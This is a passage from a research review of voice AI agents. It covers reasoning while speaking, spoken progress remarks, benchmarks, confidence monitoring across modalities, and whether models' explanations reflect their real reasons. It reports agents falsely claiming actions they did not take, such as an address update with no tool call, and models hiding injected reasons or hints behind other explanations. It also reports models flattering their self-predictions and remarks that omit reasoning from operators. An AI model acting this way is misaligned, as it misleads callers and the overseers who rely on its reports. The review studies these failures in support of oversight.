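| STITCH-S | 39 | 0.5 seconds | 56.7% | 78.0% |

Reasoning in pieces hardly lowered accuracy on average, but it lowered accuracy by six to eight percentage points on GSM8K, the hardest set. One possible reason is that the model has to start its reply before it has finished reasoning. STITCH-R needed just over three pieces of reasoning per GSM8K problem, so it was already committed to about six seconds of speech when the reasoning ended. If STITCH finds a mistake at that point, it has to correct itself aloud, whereas a text model can still change its whole reply. The first piece of speech usually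 just restates the question, which reduces this risk.

On slower hardware, an operator can shorten the pieces of reasoning without retraining the model. With 80 tokens in each piece instead of 100, STITCH kept about 90% of its accuracy. The caller would hear equally fluent speech, with no sign that the agent had reasoned less.

STITCH's spoken replies on GSM8K average 74 text tokens, while its reasoning averages 322. For mathematics, the training examples paired a full solution with a spoken version rewritten from it, so the reply should normally summarize the reasoning. To check that the reply uses the reasoning, Chiang and colleagues replaced the model's reasoning with reasoning from other models. The spoken answers became more accurate with reasoning from stronger models and less accurate with reasoning from a very small one.

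The silent text sometimes omits part of the reasoning. By GPT-4o's count, about 5% of 1,310 replies contained a calculation that the silent reasoning had not yet reached, so the model was apparently doing some of its reasoning aloud. An operator who read only the silent text would miss that step, although the caller would have heard it.

### Remarks from a second, smaller model

In *Spoken Language Models that Think Aloud*, Ao, Peng and colleagues (2026) keep the reasoning unbroken and fill the wait with short remarks. Their reasoner, built from the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Omni, writes a chain of thought about the question. A separate 0.5-billion-parameter language model writes the remarks, and a speech generator voices both the remarks and the final answer.

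The reasoner triggers the first remark as soon as it has processed the question, before it has written any reasoning. For this remark, the small model receives only the reasoner's internal representation of the caller's words. For later remarks, it also receives its own earlier remarks and the reasoner's activations from the reasoning so far. The reasoner keeps working in the background.

If a remark ends before the reasoning does, the system produces another remark about the latest finished paragraph. If the reasoning ends first, the system finishes the current remark and cancels the rest. It then adds everything it has said to the reasoner's context before the reasoner composes the answer, which keeps the answer consistent with what the caller has heard.

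On a test of spoken mathematics, progress remarks reduced the silence from 12.82 to 0.36 seconds. Accuracy was 87.6%, compared with 88.5% for a version that reasoned in silence and 74.5% for one that answered directly.

The progress remarks do not make the answer start sooner. At 40 tokens a second, the speed in the main test, they continued for 4.34 seconds after the answer could have begun. On faster hardware, the remarks may not be worth the delay. At 160 tokens a second, reasoning of the same length would take only about 3.2 seconds, but the remarks delayed the answer by another 5.66 seconds.

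Human raters still preferred the version with remarks in 85.3% of comparisons across 50 problems. But they compared it with silence, not with a stock phrase such as "let me think", so the result does not show that they valued the content of the remarks.

### Which remarks report reasoning

A remark can report reasoning only if some reasoning went into it:

| Example | What goes into it | What it can report |
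|---|---|---|
| "Let me think" | Nothing specific to the question | That there will be a delay |
| "I need to figure out how many fish disappeared" | The question, as the model understood it | What the agent heard and what it takes the task to be |
| "The distance to the shore is actually 64 feet" | Activations from the reasoning so far | An intermediate conclusion |
| "Checking your calendar" | A tool call, or only the expectation of one | An action |

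The remark about fish comes from Ao and colleagues' standard example, in which stray cats have been eating the fish in a pond. This first remark is 27 words long, and the agent finishes reasoning before it finishes saying them. The system cancels the other two remarks, so the only remark the caller hears before the answer is based on the question alone. It sounds like the start of some reasoning because DeepSeek-R1, which wrote the training examples, was instructed to make each one sound like "a partially formed spoken thought".

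Restating the question can still be useful. In the refund call, an agent that began with "You'd like fifteen dollars back" would have revealed its mistake before it paid. To stop the payment, the caller would have to interrupt, which Ao and colleagues' system does not yet support.

Their other example includes a remark that does report reasoning. Julia's leaking boat takes on two litres of water for every ten feet she rows. She rows 20 feet in 16 seconds, and the shore is 64 seconds away. The reasoner decides that "64 seconds" must be a typing error, and the agent announces, "I've realized the distance to the shore is actually 64 feet, not 64 seconds." The remark accurately reports the reasoner's conclusion, which is wrong. The user corrects it, and the agent reaches the right answer, 16 litres. Ao and colleagues present this exchange as an illustration of a possible future use, not as something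 they tested. The agent also opens the exchange by saying that Julia got "stuck", which the question does not mention.

The training may discourage such candid remarks. DeepSeek-R1 could refer only to the reasoning up to a given paragraph, but it also saw the final answer and was told not to contradict it. If the reasoning at that point favoured an answer that was later rejected, the instructions ruled out an honest remark about it. A model trained on these examples may learn to leave out false starts. It cannot leave out all of them, as the boat example shows, because it does not see the final answer when it is in use.

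A remark can also change the answer, because the reasoner has the remark in its context when it composes the answer. If the first remark misstates the question, the answer may follow the misstatement. Training encourages answers to agree with remarks, since DeepSeek-R1 also rewrote the final answers in the training data to follow on from the remarks. So agreement between a remark and the answer is weak evidence that the remark described the reasoning correctly.

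Accuracy on multi-step problems was two percentage points lower with remarks than with silent reasoning. The remarks may sometimes mislead the reasoner, but the difference could have other causes. Researchers could test whether remarks mislead it by planting a false one and seeing whether the answer changes, as they have done with written chains of thought.

### Preambles and spoken notices in products

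OpenAI released GPT-Realtime-2, a voice model for developers, in May 2026. According to OpenAI's *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API* (2026), developers can choose from five levels of reasoning, with the second lowest as the default. They can also enable preambles, short phrases such as "let me check that" that the model says before its main reply. The Decoder's *OpenAI's new voice model brings GPT-5-level reasoning to real-time conversations* calls these "stalling tricks".

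A preamble gives the caller almost no information about the reasoning, but it can still mislead. "Let me check that" implies that a check will follow, but a model could say it and then answer from memory.

GPT-Realtime-2 can also announce its tool calls with phrases such as "checking your calendar". A developer who checks such a notice against the log should also compare the times, because it may be true when the agent says it but misleading a few seconds later if the call fails. If the call does fail, the model can say "I'm having trouble with that right now", which the developer can also check against the log. The model's reasoning is harder to check. OpenAI's announcement explains how to set the amount of reasoning but does not mention a way to read it.

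Some newer systems move the harder reasoning out of the voice model. OpenAI introduced GPT-Live in ChatGPT in July 2026 and offered it to developers in September. It can listen and speak at the same time, and OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1* documentation page states that it can delegate reasoning and tool use to a backend agent. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* states that the backend at launch was GPT-5.5 and that the voice model can keep talking while GPT-5.5 works. Google's Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking, announced in September 2026, also continues the conversation while it reasons and calls tools in the background, according to Newsbricks' *Gemini 3.8 Live Extended Thinking Debuts With Advanced Voice* (2026).

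Delegation may make the reasoning easier to inspect. According to LiveKit's developer guide, *GPT-Live*, GPT-Live by default sends the work to a model on OpenAI's Responses interface. The developer should then have whatever access to the reasoning that interface normally gives.

However, the voice model may then talk about reasoning it has not received. If it says "I'm comparing the fares now" before the backend has sent anything back, it is guessing, perhaps reasonably, what the backend is doing, not reporting it. In Ao and colleagues' design, the part that composes the remarks at least has access to the reasoner's activations.

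### What voice costs in accuracy

*Voice Evaluation of Reasoning Ability* (Lin, Hu et al., 2025) measured how much worse voice systems reason than text models. Its benchmark, VERA, has 2,931 questions on contest mathematics, web research, graduate-level science, long documents and factual recall. Averaged over the five subjects, GPT-5 in text scored 40.4 percentage points higher than GPT-realtime, OpenAI's voice model at the time. In mathematics, GPT-5 scored 74.8% and GPT-realtime scored 6.1%.

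In *τ-Voice*, Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026) tested voice agents on 278 customer-service tasks, such as exchanging goods or changing a flight. They judged success mainly by whether the agent had left the right entries in the database. Voice models from OpenAI, Google and xAI completed 31% to 51% of the tasks when the caller spoke clearly in an American accent, and 26% to 38% with background noise, varied accents and interruptions. The callers were simulated and had synthetic voices, so the figures for accents are only indicative.

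Both studies also tested text models that do not reason at length before answering, and these scored much closer to the voice models:

| Test | Text model that reasons | Text model that does not | Best single voice model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, average of five subjects | 51.7% (GPT-5) | 16.5% (GPT-4o) | 11.3% (GPT-realtime) |
| Ray and colleagues, clear speech | 85% (GPT-5) | 54% (GPT-4.1) | 51% (xAI's model) |

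The gap therefore seems to come mostly from the lack of long reasoning and less from speech itself. But the models also differ in other ways, and Lin and colleagues describe their study as a diagnosis, not a controlled experiment.

More time to think does not help every model. In VERA, Audio Flamingo 3's thinking mode increased the wait from 2.4 to 15.1 seconds, but its average score fell from 1.7% to 1.5%. The questions were probably so hard for this model that reasoning could not help much. On the easier problems that Chiang and colleagues used, reasoning before speaking raised average accuracy by 16 points.

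OpenAI's voice models have improved since these tests. GPT-Realtime-2 scored 96.6% on Big Bench Audio, up from 81.4% for GPT-Realtime-1.5, the OpenAI model tested in τ-Voice. On Audio MultiChallenge, which tests whether a model follows instructions over several turns, the score rose from 34.7% to 48.5%. The Decoder notes that GPT-Realtime-2 got these scores at the two highest reasoning settings, so an agent on the default setting may do worse.

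OpenAI reports that GPT-Live-1 scores higher than its older voice mode on GPQA and BrowseComp, according to HotHardware's *OpenAI's GPT-Live Lets ChatGPT Listen And Talk At The Same Time*. Lin and colleagues took their science and web questions from these two benchmarks. The gap in reasoning is probably narrowing, at least where callers can wait for a backend model to finish.

### Good reasoning, badly reported

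A voice agent can reason well and still report its reasoning poorly to the caller. Lin and colleagues built LiveAnswer, in which GPT-5 did the reasoning and a faster model, Llama 3.3 70B, narrated it. LiveAnswer scored 59.1% in mathematics, 15.7 points below GPT-5 in text. The researchers attribute most of this loss to the narrator, which introduced contradictions as it turned the reasoning into speech. On questions about long documents, which often required an exact piece of text, LiveAnswer scored 0.2%, compared with 80.8% for GPT-5.

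The narrator began speaking 0.83 seconds after the system transcribed the question, but reasoning and speaking together took about a minute, so it was probably talking about reasoning that GPT-5 had not finished.

With Julia's boat, the reasoning was wrong but the report of it was accurate. An accuracy score measures only whether the spoken answer was right, so newer models' higher scores do not show that their remarks about their reasoning have become more accurate. To tell faulty reasoning from faulty reporting, an operator has to compare the reasoner's written conclusion with the one the caller heard.

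False reports of actions are a separate problem. Ray and colleagues classified the first critical error in each of 91 failed conversations and attributed 77 of those errors to the agent: 29 errors of logic, 26 of transcription, 12 hallucinations, and 10 cases in which the agent stopped responding or ran out of time. In one conversation, the agent said "I've updated your shipping address" without having called any tool. The counts cover only the first critical error in conversations that failed, so they do not show how often agents make such false claims.

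### Sounding sure

Callers also judge an agent by how it speaks. Ao and colleagues cite research by Herbert Clark and Jean Fox Tree on "uh" and "um", and note that pauses, hedges and self-corrections can signal how confident a speaker is. A voice agent may produce or suppress these signals for reasons unrelated to confidence. If it fills every silence with a remark, the caller no longer hears the pause that a hard question would have caused. If its training examples all sound half-formed, it may sound hesitant even when its confidence is high.

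Tone of voice raises the same difficulty. According to OpenAI, GPT-Realtime-2 can speak calmly while resolving a problem and sound upbeat when confirming that an action succeeded. An agent that wrongly reported that it had changed an address might well sound just as upbeat.

An agent's tone could serve as a report of its confidence only if the agent sounded less sure when it was wrong. Researchers could test this by asking listeners to rate how sure each answer sounded, then calculating the AUROC from the ratings, as they do with stated percentages. They would need to keep the wording constant, because words such as "probably" also affect how sure a speaker sounds.

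Words that express doubt are imprecise. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues, 2025), a research review, reports that people use and understand "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%, with an average of 42%. Speakers tend to prefer words and listeners numbers, although this varies with the subject.

The studies that Ulmer and colleagues review also found that confident speakers are persuasive at first but lose credibility when they turn out to be wrong. Trust in people who hedge is more resilient. But confident speakers lose credibility only if the listener discovers the mistake, and a caller whose address was never updated may not find out until a parcel goes missing.

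The raters who preferred Ao and colleagues' remarks to silence judged how responsive and natural the system seemed, not whether they believed its answers. To test whether spoken remarks make people too trusting, researchers could play participants a mix of right and wrong answers, each preceded by a remark about the task, a stock phrase or silence, and record which answers they accept. Giving other participants the same material in writing would show whether people believe an explanation more readily when they hear it.

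## One monitor or several: whether self-assessment carries across modalities

Most of the evidence that language models can assess their own answers comes from written questions. It applies to voice agents only if the same assessment works for spoken questions. Under the one-monitor hypothesis, a single process assesses every answer, whatever the modality (the form of the input, such as text, speech or images). The modality affects what evidence the process receives, but not how it turns evidence into confidence. Under the several-monitors hypothesis, each modality has its own process, so an agent could judge its answers well when questions are typed and badly when they are spoken.

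A developer can test an agent's confidence on typed questions and expect similar results on calls if the same monitor handles both and has access to any uncertainty about the audio. If text and voice have separate monitors, she can infer almost nothing about calls from the typed test.

### What each hypothesis predicts

Psychologists usually test the question by comparing people. They measure how well each person's confidence tracks accuracy in two tasks, such as a visual and an auditory one, and check whether the people who do well on one also do well on the other. One monitor predicts a strong correlation, and fully separate monitors predict none. Noisy measurement weakens any correlation, though:

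observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the first measure × reliability of the second)

Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between people. If reliability is 0.5 for both tasks, the observed correlation between them will be only 0.5, even if a single monitor serves both and the true correlation is 1.

With a model, researchers can also look inside. They can train a probe on typed questions to predict from the activations whether an answer will be right, then test it on spoken questions. A simple probe computes a score from the activations h:

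score = w · h + b

Training sets the weights w and the constant b. If one monitor serves both modalities, the same direction, w, should separate right answers from wrong ones in both, and the probe should do nearly as well on speech as a probe trained on speech. If the monitors are separate, the probe's AUROC on speech should be near 0.5, even where a speech-trained probe works well.

Calibration would be a poor measure for this test. If speech shifts all the activations by the same vector c, every score changes by w · c, where w is the probe's weight vector. The probe's probabilities then become too high or too low, but their order stays the same, and so does the AUROC.

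A probe can also transfer from text to speech without showing that the model uses one monitor for both. It may have learned only which topics are hard, so the spoken test should cover different topics. A cascade will pass whenever its transcript is correct, because its text model then receives the same input as it would from typing. An end-to-end model that transcribes speech internally, as Ultravox seems to, would pass for much the same reason. Misheard questions are more informative, because typed questions contain no mishearing. If a probe trained on text flagged misheard questions, that would be strong evidence that doubt about the sound feeds into the same monitor.

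| Test | One monitor | Several monitors |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation between modalities, across people or models | High, after allowing for noise | Near zero |
| Text-trained probe on clear speech | Nearly as good as a speech-trained probe | Near chance, even if a speech-trained probe works |
| Text-trained probe on misheard questions | Flags them, if doubt about the sound reaches the monitor | Misses them |

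### People judging what they see, hear and feel

In *Behavioral, Modeling, and Electrophysiological Evidence for Supramodality in Human Metacognition* (2018), Faivre, Filevich and colleagues compared confidence in tasks that used hearing, touch, vision, or hearing and vision together. They measured metacognitive efficiency (the M-ratio), which adjusts for skill at the task. It correlated across the tasks, as we would expect if one monitor served all these senses. The models that best fitted confidence in the combined task also merged sound and vision into one representation. In recordings of the brain's electrical activity (EEG), the researchers found similar signs of confidence in the visual and combined tasks. Both tasks involve vision, however, so the EEG result is weaker evidence that vision and hearing share a monitor.

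*Human Metacognition Across Domains* (Rouault, McWilliams and colleagues, 2018) pooled 19 experiments from 12 papers. In the nine that compared two or more perceptual tasks, the average correlation in metacognitive ability between tasks was 0.55 (95% interval 0.34 to 0.76). In the ten that compared perception with memory, it was 0.09 (−0.02 to 0.21). The average over all 19 was 0.27, but that figure describes neither group well.

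A correlation of 0.55 means two perceptual tasks share about 30% of the variation in people's scores. This could reflect a single monitor measured with a reliability of 0.55, or partly separate monitors measured more precisely. Some of the experiments also used the AUROC, which rises with skill, so some of the correlation may come from people being good at both tasks. Rouault and colleagues discuss Faivre and colleagues' results in the same review, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

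Davidson, Aiyer and Yeung (2025), in *An Automatic Domain-General Error Signal Is Shared across Tasks*, looked for a shared signal within each person, an approach much closer to the probe test. Their 21 participants first judged, under time pressure, which of two squares contained more dots. The researchers had not yet mentioned confidence. The participants then judged, without time pressure, whether the second of two tones was higher or lower than the first, and rated their confidence from "sure wrong" to "sure correct". The researchers adjusted both tasks so each person would be right about 84% of the time.

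For each person, they trained a classifier to distinguish errors from right answers in the visual task, using EEG activity from 250 to 350 milliseconds after the response. With no further training, the classifier also distinguished right from wrong answers about the tones better than chance when applied to activity from 457 to 625 milliseconds after the response. Classifiers trained on activity measured from the moment the dots appeared did not transfer.

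The classifier could not have succeeded just by recognising fast responses. Errors were faster than right answers in the visual task (0.43 against 0.46 seconds) but slower in the auditory one (1.27 against 0.99 seconds), so a classifier that treated fast responses as errors would have mistaken right answers for errors in the auditory task.

The transfer was only partial. The classifier identified right answers about the tones, but its average score for wrong ones was never significantly above a 50% chance of error. One likely reason is that participants missed most of their own mistakes, rating 77% of them between a guess and "sure correct". The classifier's score also predicted confidence on trials where people thought they were right, but mainly for participants whose confidence tracked their accuracy well. The relationship was not statistically significant among answers that were actually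 right.

### Where the human studies disagree

The evidence conflicts most over memory. Suppose a single monitor explained both of Rouault and colleagues' averages, and the perceptual measures had a reliability of 0.55. A correlation with memory as low as 0.09 would then require the memory measures to have a reliability of about 0.015 (0.09² ÷ 0.55), which is almost pure noise. Even a correlation of 0.21, the top of the interval, would require a reliability of only 0.08. Noise alone is therefore unlikely to explain the low correlation.

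The format of the tasks could explain more. Rouault and colleagues point out that some studies compared a yes-or-no task with a choice between two options, and that people judge their "no" answers much less accurately than their "yes" answers. *Cross-Domain Association in Metacognitive Efficiency Depends on First-Order Task Types* supports this explanation. In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, people did two memory tasks, a visual task and a test of executive function (the ability to plan and control one's actions). Efficiency correlated reliably between tasks in five of the six pairs, including vision and memory for facts, although accuracy on those two tasks did not correlate.

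Not all the senses seem to share a monitor either. In *Metacognition across sensory modalities*, Beck, Peña-Vivas and colleagues (2019) asked people to judge painful heat, harmless warmth and visual contrast, after matching their performance across the three. Metacognitive efficiency, or how well people could tell their correct judgments from their mistakes given their performance, varied independently between pain and the other two senses. Their average confidence, however, correlated strongly across all three. A person's general level of confidence can therefore carry over between senses even when the ability to notice mistakes does not. A language model that reported 95% confidence on every question, typed or spoken, would be an extreme case, because its confidence would match across modalities without helping to identify its mistakes.

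People may also use one method to judge their decisions across senses, with different settings for each sense. *Modality independent or modality specific?* found that the same class of mathematical model best described confidence in visual and auditory decisions, but with different parameter values. Yet participants in *Confidence as a Common Currency between Vision and Audition* were about as good at comparing their confidence in two decisions when one was visual and the other auditory as when both used the same sense. Based on brain imaging, Rouault and colleagues suggest that people have a general feeling of confidence and attach information about the particular task to it.

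The human evidence therefore favours a partly shared monitor for seeing and hearing, but it doesn't settle whether memory shares it too. Spoken questions involve both hearing and memory, since an agent asked for the capital of Australia has to hear the question correctly and recall the answer. If models resembled people, an agent that could tell which facts it was unsure of might still be poor at noticing that it had misheard. But models learn very differently from people, so they have to be tested separately.

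### Confidence in models that accept images

Zhou, Chang and Wu (2025), in *ConfProBench*, tested 14 models on 1,200 school and competition problems in science and mathematics. Each problem had text only, one image or several images. The models read another model's solution and gave the probability that each step was correct. For most of them, sensitivity was highest on problems with several images, while calibration was much the same for all three types of input.

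At first sight, this suggests a monitor that depends on the modality in one respect but not the other. However, the sensitivity score is:

sensitivity = average over types of error of (mean probability given to correct steps − mean probability given to steps with that error)

The task is to judge whether a step is correct, so the probability the model gives is also its answer. A high score therefore means that the model was good at finding mistakes in someone else's work, not that it knew when its own verdicts were wrong. The problems also differed between input types, so mistakes in the problems with several images may have been easier to find. Similar calibration across input types is also weak evidence for a single monitor, because a model that used the probability scale the same way on every input could be equally well calibrated on all of them without being able to identify its errors.

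*Instinct vs. Reflection* (Dang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested models on multiple-choice questions about images and compared the probability each model gave to the letter of its chosen option with the confidence it stated in that answer. The two often differed, and models sometimes stated high confidence in an option to which they had given a low probability. Kumaran and colleagues had found a similar gap on text questions, so the switch from text to images need not be the cause.

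Dang and colleagues combined the two figures with a measure of how well they agreed and two measures of how clearly the probabilities favoured one option. They trained a simple formula to turn these into a single estimate, then shifted all the estimates so that their average matched the model's accuracy. They report that this improved calibration and the detection of wrong answers. The improvement comes from outside the model, as it does when a model's percentages are relabelled. When a model gave no confidence figure, they recorded 50 out of 100, so their figures for stated confidence include doubt that the model had not expressed.

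*Using Tools From Animal Psychology to Measure Metacognition in Artificial Intelligence* uses a test that does not ask AI systems how confident they are. Vision-language models, which accept images and text, and agents trained by reinforcement learning chose between two stimuli. They received a reward for a right choice and a penalty for a wrong one, and could decline to choose. The researchers measured how often the systems declined as the stimuli became more alike, and found "some limited evidence" that the systems monitored their own uncertainty.

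A system could produce the same pattern by declining whenever two stimuli look alike, a rule an observer could apply just as well. To exclude this explanation, researchers could hold similarity constant and check whether each system declines the particular pairs it gets wrong when it has to choose.

### The same content as text, image and speech

A model's confidence may differ between modalities because it understands or uses the content differently, rather than because it monitors itself differently. In *Transcribe, Then Reason*, Li and Shi (2026) tested for differences in understanding by asking models to read back facts they could not already know, presented either as text or as an image of that text. Leading models did equally well with both, even with 48 facts on a page, and did worse when the researchers blurred the image. In a similar test with speech, a model seemed to do worse than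 with text when the voice was synthetic and robotic, but the gap disappeared with a clear voice.

Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026), in *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, tested how models use content that contradicts what they believe. They kept only questions that a model answered in the same way five times out of five, then gave it a passage supporting a different answer, as text or as an image of the text. They counted the model as following the passage only if all three of its replies did so. Converting their published scores into ratios shows how many times as often each model followed the image as the text in two sets of questions:

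| Model | ConflictQA | NQ-Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.50 | 1.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.36 | 1.08 |
| GPT-4o | 1.22 | 0.74 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 1.03 | 1.14 |
| LLaVA-v1.6, smaller version | 0.83 | 0.49 |

Requiring three matching replies exaggerates the differences. If the replies were independent, Claude's 2.50 would correspond to a ratio of about 1.36 for a single reply, since 1.36 cubed is about 2.5. Most of the 13 models had small gaps on ConflictQA. But when Lee and colleagues gave a model a text and an image that supported different wrong answers, which one it favoured often depended on their order. Reversing the order reversed the overall preference of eight models on ConflictQA and six on NQ-Swap.

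These findings do not conflict with Li and Shi's. A model that reads back a new fact can rely only on the input, so Li and Shi's test measures whether the model can read it. Lee and colleagues' models had to choose between the input and their own belief, so that test also measures how much weight they gave the input. A model can read text and images equally well but give one more weight than the other. Difficulty reading images could explain why LLaVA followed images less often than text, but not why Claude followed them more often.

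Li and Shi's main experiment also shows that a model can take in content and then fail to use it. When Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed long recordings and papers in one pass, its reviews covered about two-thirds of the facts on average. Its transcripts of the same sources contained 99.7% of the facts the reviews left out. Having the model write each review from its transcript improved coverage for 16 of the 21 sources and reduced unsupported claims for 18. Li and Shi attribute the omissions to taking in a source and writing a long review in a single response, not to the modality.

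Neither paper measured confidence, but both affect how researchers should measure it. If Claude gives more weight to a passage in an image, it may also be more confident in the answer that the passage supports. That difference in confidence would look like a second monitor even if a single monitor were correctly reporting a stronger preference. Using clear speech and questions that contain no disputed evidence would avoid most of the problem.

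### An experiment that could decide between them

The most direct test would ask an end-to-end model the same questions in text, clear speech and noisy speech, and compare its confidence only after matching its accuracy across the three formats. Otherwise, noise that lowered the model's accuracy would also lower its AUROC, even if the model monitored itself perfectly.

Human studies match accuracy by making one task easier or harder. Here the questions have to stay the same, so researchers could damage the typed versions instead:

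1. Collect about 1,000 questions, recorded by human speakers because synthetic speech can be unrealistically clear. A model that answered 84% of them correctly would make about 160 errors.
2. Ask each question as text, as clear speech and as speech with added noise, and have the model state its confidence after each answer.
3. Blank out letters in the typed questions until the model's accuracy equals its accuracy on noisy speech. Visible gaps are better than substituted words, because a plausible wrong word would give the model no reason for doubt.
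4. In a separate run, have the model repeat each spoken question, to identify the ones it misheard.
5. Compare the AUROC of stated confidence between conditions with equal accuracy.
6. Train a probe on the typed questions and test it on spoken questions about other topics, counting misheard questions separately.

A cascade with the same text backbone should go through the same steps. If the end-to-end model's confidence falls on misheard questions and the cascade's does not, the difference probably comes from the sound. The probe matters more than a correlation across models would, because with only 13 models a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant by the usual standard, and models from the same family are not independent.

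Jung and Choi's study of Korean questions already used much of this design, but it measured the accuracy of the answers, not confidence in them. Adding a question about confidence to a similar study would take fairly little extra work, but the probe also requires access to the activations.

A text-trained probe could well give mixed results on spoken questions, detecting when the agent lacks the knowledge to answer but not when it has misheard the question. Two earlier findings suggest this. Kuan and colleagues' uncertainty measures were worse at identifying errors of perception than errors of reasoning on one speech benchmark, and Nesterenko and colleagues' probe for invented answers found no usable signal in activations from the recording alone. A developer who got this result could rely on typed questions to test how well an agent judges its knowledge, but would need a separate detector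 for mishearing.

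## From self-report to fact: how much a report proves about what the system is doing

When a shop's agent refunds fifteen dollars and explains, "I refunded fifteen because that is what you asked for", it makes a claim about a cause. Anyone who accepts the claim as fact relies on an argument like this one:

1. The agent says it did X because of R.
2. It has access to R, meaning that information about R's part in the decision is available to it when it answers.
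3. That information causes the report.
4. Nothing in training bends the report.
5. So R was the reason.

Some older systems met these conditions by design. MYCIN, a 1970s medical program, applied written rules to a patient's data and could answer "why?" by displaying the rules it had used. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of methods for interpreting models, treats using language models to explain themselves as a continuation of such work. But a language model has no list of rules to display, so each premise needs its own evidence.

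### What "because" claims

Confirming that the agent gave R as its reason is easier than saying what would make the claim true, because an influence can be spread across many parts of a decision. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied models that had followed a hint without mentioning it. The researchers copied growing portions of the models' written reasoning into prompts without the hint, and measured how often the model then reached the hinted answer. The rate usually rose gradually rather than jumping at one sentence. The hint had apparently biased many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. For example, models wrote "Wait" 30% less often when they had a hint.

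Researchers can still test the claim by changing R and seeing whether the behaviour changes. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applies this test to ordinary behaviour. In one case, a short random-number function had a parameter named "max" that did not set the maximum, and Gemma 3 27B misstated the function's range in 26 of 30 attempts. When the researchers renamed the function's two parameters "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 attempts. The names were therefore a cause of the error, regardless of how the network processed them.

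A successful test of this kind does not show that R was the only cause. Such tests also work badly for unstable behaviour. If a model changes the name of a story's heroine after almost any edit to the prompt, no particular edit explains the change. Karvonen and colleagues filtered out such cases.

### Whether the agent has access to its reasons

An agent may know what influences AI systems in general without knowing what influenced it. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested this with nine models, three of which they ran both with and without reasoning. Each model predicted how often it would behave in a certain way under different conditions, for example how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure from a user in each of a range of academic subjects. The researchers then compared the predictions with the measured rates:

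| Who answered, and about whom | What the model saw | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The model, about itself | A description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model, about itself | The exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model, about "capable AI agents in general" | The exact test questions | 0.28 |
| The other models, each about itself | The exact test questions | 0.35 |

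Answers matched a model's behavior just as well when the question didn't mention the model, and other models' self-descriptions matched its behavior better than its own did. Yet there was plenty specific to each model that a self-description could have captured, at least on some tests. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that the share of reliable variation specific to one model ranged from about 4% on a test of capability to about 97% on tests of whether agents follow a company's policies.

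The main reply is that knowing one's tendencies differs from knowing why one made a particular decision. Blandfort and Pawar point out that the computation behind a single response could carry information about that response, whereas no single computation contains a rate over many situations. An agent might therefore not know its habits but still have access to the reason for one refund. Opus 4.1's partial access to whether it had meant to write a word is evidence of this narrower kind of self-knowledge.

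### Whether access produces the report

An agent can also have the reason available and give a different one. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. Einstein appeared in over 99% of the answers. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's own chain of thought, telling it to avoid Einstein. A plausible version gave the reason that pseudoscientific groups had exploited his name. An extreme version declared a hatred of humans. Afterwards, they asked the model why it had left him out. The table gives averages over 50 such requests:

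| Model | Still named the item, extreme version | Still named the item, plausible version | Disclosed the extreme reason | Disclosed the plausible reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 26.4% | 43.6% | 5.1% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 8.1% | 7.1% | 17.9% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 7.8% | 13.9% | 1.0% | 14.2% |

The inserted reasoning clearly changed the answers, but the models mostly gave other reasons for the omission, such as wanting to cover a range of fields. One reply described the hidden instruction in detail, so the model could still access the earlier reasoning at least in that case.

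The disclosure rates may be somewhat too low. The researchers report a follow-up for every altered run, even when the model had named the item anyway and so had no omission to explain. A model might also reasonably disown an outburst that somebody else wrote. Disowning the plausible reasons is harder to justify, yet two of the three models disclosed them in only about a third of cases or fewer.

A report can also be accurate without such access. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, most models described the preferences behind their choices better than chance before any training on the preferences the researchers assigned to characters. The researchers suspect that common sense shaped both the choices and the descriptions. They then trained the models on choices that followed the characters' preferences, which were randomly generated, so the models could not infer them from common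 sense. A 32-billion-parameter model still came to report these preferences fairly well, although its training covered only the choices.

An earlier version of the same model chose almost as well but reported its preferences poorly. When the researchers removed layers from both versions, they found that the preference information was five or six layers earlier in the version that reported well. To report accurately, a model apparently needs the information to be where the process that writes the report can use it, not just somewhere in the network.

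### Whether training bends the report

Developers train models to be helpful and harmless, which could bias how models describe themselves. Blandfort and Pawar found that where a high rate would be harmful, models predicted a rate 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for a generic AI agent. On the capability test, where a high rate is desirable, models predicted a higher rate for themselves than for the generic agent.

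A bias can be partly corrected if its direction is known. Blandfort and Pawar suggest asking an agent about a generic agent instead of itself, which removes much of the flattery and predicts behaviour at least as well. But the answer is no longer a self-report, and it can't show how the agent differs from others.

A self-critical explanation is not necessarily accurate either. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) asked six leading models to guess an author's age group, told them the correct answer and had them explain their reasoning. DeepSeek V4 was the most self-critical. It used a word such as "stereotype" in 68 of 114 explanations and began 108 by thanking the user. In separate sessions, it had the lowest accuracy and the highest stated confidence of the six. This shows that a humble explanation can come from a model that is usually overconfident. It does not prove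 that the self-criticism was wrong, because the model could not benefit from its earlier explanations in those sessions.

### People who explain choices they did not make

People fail some of the same tests. In 1977 the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described an experiment in which shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and nearly all denied its influence when asked. Nisbett and Wilson also argued that people's explanations tend to match the guesses of outside observers, which suggests that both draw on shared theories of what influences people. Blandfort and Pawar's comparison between models uses the same logic.

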